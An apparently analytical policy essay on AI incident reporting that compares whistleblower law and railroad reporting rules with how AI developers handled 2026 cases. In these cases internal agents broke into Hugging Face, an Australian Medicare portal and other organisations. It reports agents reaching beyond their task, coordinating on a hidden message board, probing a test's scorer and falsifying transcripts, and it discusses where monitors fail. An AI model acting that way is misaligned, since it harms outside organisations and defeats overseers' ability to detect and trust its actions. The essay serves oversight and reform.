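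The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts included them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

None of these laws gives employees immunity for their own mistakes when they report them. An engineer who mistakenly lets a model out onto the internet can still be fired for it after reporting it, so she has about as much reason to keep quiet as a Danish air traffic controller had before 2001.

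### European law and the proposed federal act

EU law covers more people. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and normally respond within three months. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation does not have to prove the employer's motive, because the employer must justify its action. Whistleblowers may also go to the press if nobody acts on their report in time or the public is in imminent danger. A confidentiality agreement cannot take these rights away.

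However, the directive protects reports of breaches, so a European employee worried about a lawful but dangerous project has less protection than a covered employee in California. The EU's code partly fills this gap, because its measures for a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security flaws that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category would cover risks that no law yet forbids. Grassley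 tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

### What four developers have published

California and Illinois require large developers to have an internal channel but do not require them to publish its rules, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to release. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The other six included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

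OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy bans retaliation and gives staff a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released former employees from their non-disparagement terms.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out how the company would manage the risks of more capable models. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. The officer would regularly report substantial cases to the board, and complaints about the officer could go directly to board members. Anthropic also promised to protect people who reported from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. As at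 the Belt Railway, one senior person is responsible for the plan and receives complaints about it, but Anthropic is more open about what reaches the board. However, the channel was for breaches of Anthropic's own policy, and an accident can happen without a breach.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta have been covered by general corporate codes of conduct, which forbid retaliation and let employees raise concerns anonymously. These codes deal with many subjects, including bribery and harassment, and were not written for AI incidents. A researcher could learn little from them about who would investigate a model's unexpected behaviour, or whether the board would hear of it.

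By the end of 2024, then, OpenAI and Anthropic had made the most specific promises, but these are weak evidence of how safe their employees feel. Edmondson found that openness differed widely between units within the same hospital, and no AI developer has published a comparable survey of its teams.

### Compared with a railroad's internal control plan

The table gives the nearest equivalent, for an AI developer, of each of the ten components of a railroad's plan.

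| Component of a railroad's plan | Nearest equivalent for AI developers |
|---|---|
| 1. Policy of complete reporting and no harassment | Bans on retaliation in California and Illinois; no required policy of complete reporting |
| 2. Circulation of the policy and a complaint procedure | Notices to covered employees, and an anonymous channel with monthly updates |
| 3. Forms or computer system | A state form for the final report; nothing on records inside the company |
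| 4. How staff process the forms | A general account, in the framework, of how the company identifies and responds to incidents |
| 5. Review of information from other departments | None |
| 6. Collection of cost data | None, although one test depends on $1 billion of damage |
| 7. Communication between the reporting office and other departments | None |
| 8. Updating and amending reports | Optional in the three states; required by the EU code |
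| 9. A named officer to audit reporting every year | No named officer; outside audits in Illinois and under the accord |
| 10. Who holds the information and whom they answer to | Named contacts in New York and Illinois, and a general account of governance in the framework |

The American AI laws are strongest on the second component, where they exceed the railroad rule by requiring monthly updates and reports to directors. They are weakest on the fifth to seventh, which cover the flow of information between departments. GAO traced most of the railroads' errors to that flow, and an AI developer could easily have the same trouble. Suppose a security engineer sees unusual network traffic, a researcher on another team reads a transcript in which a model hides what it is doing, and a lawyer decides what to report. Each may know part of a reportable incident, but no state law requires the company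 to combine what they know. A large developer's framework could require this, but the laws leave the framework's details to the company.

New York and Illinois require each large developer to name three contacts, whose only stated job is to receive questions from the government. A developer can name them without making anyone responsible for finding and reporting incidents, so the contacts need not do the job of the railroads' reporting officer.

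Illinois comes closest to the railroads' yearly audit, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. Because the framework has to cover incident response, an auditor could check whether staff followed the company's own procedure. But the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, which the audit does not have to cover. The legislature evidently saw the value of auditing incident reporting, because it lets developers comply by following a federal law instead only if that law requires outside audits of such reporting.

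The developer also chooses and pays the Illinois auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The act forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules help, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and nobody repeats a sample of the work to check it.

All three states can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, much as the Federal Railroad Administration can impose a second fine on a railroad for departing from its plan. The railroad fine applies only when the departure has caused a reporting error, whereas a state can fine a developer for the departure alone. This gives the framework more force, but it also gives developers a reason to word it vaguely, as the railroad rule does for railroads. A developer can also change a promise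 that becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Railroad inspectors can also ask for the medical and claims records behind a report. The state AI laws do not give the offices that receive incident reports a similar right to examine a developer's logs, though an attorney general who already suspected a violation might obtain them through an investigation or lawsuit. Members of the public can report incidents to the same offices, which could give a state a second source of information. However, the offices are required to review only the reports from developers.

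## What the incidents of 2026 show about self-reporting by AI developers

Between January and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running internally broke into the computer systems of at least six other organisations. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Neither company had meant its agents to attack outsiders. No known deaths or injuries resulted, so California's law probably did not require the developers to report most of these cases. But both companies disclosed enough dates to show how long they took to discover the break-ins and tell the organisations affected.

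### When each party found out

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the organisation heard from the developer | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
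| Anthropic, three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic, reviewing old runs, in at least two of the three | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth organisation | January | Anthropic, in a later search | August | By early September | September |

The next table turns these dates into delays. Anthropic gave only the month of its earliest cases, so those delays are ranges or minimums.

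| Case | From the event until the developer knew | From then until it told the organisation | From the event until the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case of the three | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | At least 6 months | Less than 6 weeks | At least 7 months |

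The Australian government puts the Medicare delay at 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent gained access, so the delay was 83 days in local time.

### OpenAI's early warnings

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. It cut off the intruder on 13 July, according to Dubach, and announced the attack three days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible.

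On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their own tests, which measured how well models could attack software. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them, so both companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack.

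But OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board, where agents meant to work separately were leaving notes for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to one of the tests and to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

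After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and made repairs, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's failure came after the first of the four steps between an event and the regulator's database. Its staff noticed the agents' behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Staff also seem to have classified the early events first as a tolerable side effect of testing and then as damage to a server, when the main problem was the agents' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.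 In 1987, GAO found much the same problem at the railroads, where the claims office often knew what the safety office had left out.

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. This was quick, but Hugging Face and the police were already looking for the intruder. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of detection was high, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. The Medicare case is a better test of what a developer does when nobody else knows about an incident.

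### Thirty days before an email

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. When an Australian health agency's website blocked its access to some data, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It then waited 30 days to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal. OpenAI explained the delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according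 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

A rough warning in mid-August would have been useful, because Services Australia could have closed the portal about a month earlier. It took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness. To do that, it needed to know where the weakness was, not everything the agent had done.

The report also passed slowly through government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and told Australia's signals intelligence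 agency that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

Australian ministers were right to complain about OpenAI's delay, but their own agencies were responsible for those nine days. The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so the organisation receiving a report may want to keep it quiet too. The wording of the email probably made matters worse. It explained that an agent had already used the vulnerability to read internal files, but its label and destination made it look like the reports researchers routinely send government agencies, many of which describe vulnerabilities nobody has exploited.

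On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incidents. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the Medicare case was not among them. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI promises an initial public notice "as soon as possible", so the cases that matter most to outsiders have the loosest deadline. OpenAI has a reasonable motive for delaying the public notice, since publicity could help attackers before the affected organisation has fixed the weakness, but this does not justify delaying a private warning to that organisation.

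### What Anthropic found in its old logs

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests because of OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the company started the review on 23 July, suspended all such tests the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. Its models had been looking for hidden information in practice exercises and had treated real systems on the internet as part of the exercise. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

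Anthropic was therefore slow to notice the intrusions, though it quickly forwarded what it found. The logs had been available since April, and searching them took about a day once somebody started. According to The State of AI, two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic reported six affected runs among 141,006, four of which involved the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). An auditor who picked transcripts at random would have needed to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the six. Somebody has to search all the logs by computer to find incidents this rare.

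Even a full search of the listed logs can miss incidents if the list is incomplete. Anthropic's review missed a separate batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. That batch contained the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January (SecurityWeek).

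These discoveries were connected. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI understand its own agents, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's later search of its old runs found the Medicare case. OpenAI might have identified the attack on Hugging Face from its own alert of 19 July, but the delays would probably have been longer if Hugging Face had not caught the intruder. A developer that has never searched its old logs can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents, even if some have occurred.

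Victims are also an unreliable second source. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the first three organisations in Anthropic's cases all had intrusions, but at most two of the five noticed them themselves. Outside evidence exposed Honda, Cruise and Tokyo Electric, but an AI agent can enter and leave a system without the system's owner ever knowing.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR to examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received material that an ordinary incident report would not contain: about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

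METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own account. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack and the agents' interest in the scoring system as secondary. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The difference affects prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that is looking for the scoring rules.

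METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but they show that a developer cannot assume its transcripts are accurate. A flight recording is more reliable than the pilot's account partly because the pilot cannot easily edit it.

METR's investigators got better evidence from OpenAI by asking for it. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after METR pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited the team back twice and supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts.

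OpenAI still decided what METR could investigate. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the May warnings. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope, so the investigators could not establish why the May and June warnings went no further. Only OpenAI has looked into that question, which is the most important one for incident reporting.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 extracts of raw reasoning. METR wrote that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to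 March 2026)*, on an earlier project covering several companies, describes leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR does not depend on the firms it examines for fees, but it does depend on them for access.

A later METR project compared Anthropic's public statements with its internal data. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. This was not an incident report, and "understates" is METR's judgement, but readers of the public report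 could not make the comparison themselves. METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### How far logs can replace reporters

Besides searching its logs after an incident, a developer can have another AI model read the agents' written reasoning as they work and raise an alert. OpenAI had such monitors on much of its other work but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

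That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted after one incident should do well on that incident but may do worse on the next. The adjusted monitor would also have added only one more warning to those staff had already seen. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts addresses that problem more directly, because it requires a response. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

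False alarms will make this rule take a lot of staff time to follow. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review of old activity covered "billions" of runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, a billion runs would produce 100,000 false alarms. Staff who spend their days dismissing alerts may dismiss a real one, as OpenAI's on-call staff may have done in June.

Logs are also less useful for harm that happens outside the developer's systems. A developer may see a conversation in which its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not what the user did next. It has no logs from people who run a downloadable model on their own computers. Logs are most complete for agents that the developer runs itself, and all six break-ins involved such agents.

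### What to collect

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines AI incidents broadly, to include near misses. It compares reporting schemes in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides, and identifies seven choices a designer has to make: the goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident to cover, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's name, and what happens after a report is made.

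Like the Institute of Medicine, they suggest separate schemes for learning and accountability. They also favour several channels for different kinds of reporter, because no single group sees everything. In aviation, for example, one study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the American regulator's records, with at least ten other systems supplementing the main one.

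Most of Wei and Heim's advice comes from common practice in those industries rather than from tests of what works, so it is more useful for listing options than for choosing among them. The categories of incident are also unsettled. Wei and Heim cover safety incidents but exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. The 2026 cases don't fit neatly into either category, because each was a safety failure for the developer and a security breach for the organisation it affected.

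The AI Incident Database has collected public reports of harm for years, mostly without help from developers. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), writes that he had hoped companies and governments would run their own databases and share the contents. This has not happened, and he blames liability law. Companies avoid writing honest accounts of how a product hurt someone because the victim's lawyer could use them against the company.

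McGregor therefore recommends that governments start with security incidents, which they have experience collecting. This would have covered all the 2026 break-ins and is probably the easiest scheme to set up. The scheme would leave out other serious harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself, and McGregor accepts that governments would have to add those later. He welcomed H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, because it is meant to define the full range of terms and starts with voluntary reporting.

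His advice to companies is riskier. He suggests that their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Engineers might learn more, but a regulator could find a list of improvements with no record of the accidents that led to them. The Federal Railroad Administration refused a similar request from the railroads about their annual self-audits. A better compromise would limit how courts can use a report but let the regulator read all of it.

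### Who should receive the reports

No organisation runs an incident reporting system for AI like the one NASA runs for American aviation. Public databases are not a substitute, because they depend on information that is already public. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an automatically generated entry in a monitor that collects news reports. It could not have included the April break-ins before Anthropic disclosed them.

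Incident reports could go to many recipients that follow the same rules. Wei and Heim describe a 2024 proposal by Dixon and Frase, from Georgetown University, for a hybrid scheme in which government, industry and non-profits would use a single reporting standard. A shared standard would make it easier to match a developer's account with a victim's, but it would not give companies any new reason to report. According to McGregor, the lack of such reasons is the main obstacle.

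The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, in which participating organisations would share what they learn from AI failures. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot who has reported his own mistake to NASA, supports the idea but objects to its structure, in which participating organisations would run the exchange and governments would be "non-controlling observers". He worries that companies could keep embarrassing lessons to themselves by calling them unsafe to publish. He wants individual reports kept confidential and the lessons made public, with narrow and temporary exceptions.

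His objection is strongest on publication. NASA's scheme is useful to small operators and private pilots because they can read its database, and an exchange open only to its members would not help a university or a start-up that runs the same kind of agent. American air traffic controllers prefer their employer's program to NASA's, which suggests that the lack of a public recipient may matter less for getting people to report.

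Justin Flores, a reader of Accascina's essay, doubted that legislators would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get for reporting to NASA, especially after a summer of break-ins. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft on radar, while an AI regulator would depend on what the companies chose to tell it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record. It would, but an exchange that relies on companies' own reports would have missed the Medicare case until August and Anthropic's first three cases until late July, because the developers did not know about them before then.

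Immunity for an engineer is easier to defend than immunity for a company. A developer could promise not to punish an employee who reports a badly configured test, while remaining liable for any harm the test caused others. SAFE seems designed for organisations, so employees would need a separate way to report.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that developers log incidents systematically and have outside researchers lead or review the investigation of the most serious ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, so there would be plenty of cases to study. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that raw records are useful, but that the developer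 should not set the investigation's dates or decide whether it covers the developer's own response. A regulator could set standard terms for investigations before the next incident, when no company yet knows which one the terms will embarrass.

### A reporting design for one developer

The table sets out a reporting scheme for a hypothetical developer that runs ten million agent tasks a month in training and testing, along with the support for each feature. "Measured" means someone has measured the feature's effect, though usually in another industry. "Analogy" means experience elsewhere supports the feature but doesn't isolate its effect. "Judgement" means the feature rests on reasoning from the 2026 cases.

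| Feature | Step it protects | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Record every case in which an agent reaches a system, account or file outside its task, harmful or not | Recording | Analogy: hospitals that defined harm narrowly left much of it out |
| Monitor every run that uses tools, working from one complete list of runs | Noticing | Measured: at one airline, crews had reported only 11% of the events that flight data revealed |
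| Keep a second record of network activity where agents cannot change it | Noticing | Judgement: agents falsified parts of some transcripts |
| Plant staged incidents and count how many reach the incident officer | Noticing, reporting and recording | Judgement |
| Compare security alerts, researchers' notes and outside complaints every week | Recording | Measured: inspectors found no more errors at Burlington Northern after it linked its injury and claims data |
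| Have the incident officer answer to someone outside research and product teams | Recording and forwarding | Analogy: Conrail's reporting officers were too close to managers competing for safety awards |
| Do not punish honest mistakes that staff report within 72 hours | Reporting | Analogy: Danish controllers reported more under such a rule, but other things changed too |
| Do not tie bonuses or targets to a low incident count | Reporting | Analogy: Network Rail's targets and contracts |
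| Let staff report to an outside body as well | Reporting | Analogy: NASA's scheme for pilots |
| Warn an affected organisation within 24 hours of reasonably believing that an agent got in, and correct the details later | Forwarding | Judgement: the Medicare delay |
| Publish a first notice within 12 business days of that warning, unless an outside reviewer agrees to a delay | Forwarding | Judgement |
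| Let the regulator choose the auditor, pay from a common fund and recheck part of the work | Accuracy of the records | Measured: the Gujarat trial cut false reports by about 80% |

The monitoring would be practical if false alarms were rare. If one run in 10,000 set off a false alarm, the developer would get 1,000 false alarms a month. Dismissing them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one full-time employee. If the rate were one in 1,000, the developer would need ten people, and some of them would probably start closing alerts without reading them.

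Staged incidents would let a developer measure the share of incidents that never reach its incident officer, which most industries can only estimate. A hospital cannot ethically injure patients to see whether nurses report it, but a developer can have a harmless test agent contact a decoy system without telling the monitoring team. If 59 staged incidents all reach the officer, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar incidents are being missed. This result does not cover kinds of incident that staff have not thought to stage, and before May 2026 few would have thought of a message board. The drills should test people as well as software, because OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June but its staff let the test continue.

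The developer would give the 24-hour warning by telephone and email to a named person at the affected organisation and to the national cybersecurity agency. It would report that an agent had got in, when, and through which system, even if it did not yet know what the agent had read. Some early warnings would be wrong, but a developer that waited until it was certain would avoid embarrassment by leaving the victim unwarned. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists several later changes to the companies' first public accounts of that attack and argues that dated corrections are a normal part of honest reporting.

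The Medicare case gives an idea of what the scheme could achieve. If OpenAI had followed only the 24-hour rule, it would have told Services Australia about 55 days after the break-in instead of 84. If its monitors had caught the agent on the day of the break-in but the company had still taken 30 days to investigate, it would have told the agency after 30 days. With both same-day detection and the 24-hour rule, it would have done so within about a day. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter deadline, but the deadline would cost much less and a developer could adopt it immediately.

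A developer can introduce most of these features without waiting for a law, but it cannot make its auditor independent by itself. Until a regulator chooses the auditors, several developers could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign auditors at random. No participating developer could then pick a lenient auditor, and a company that refused to join would have to explain why.
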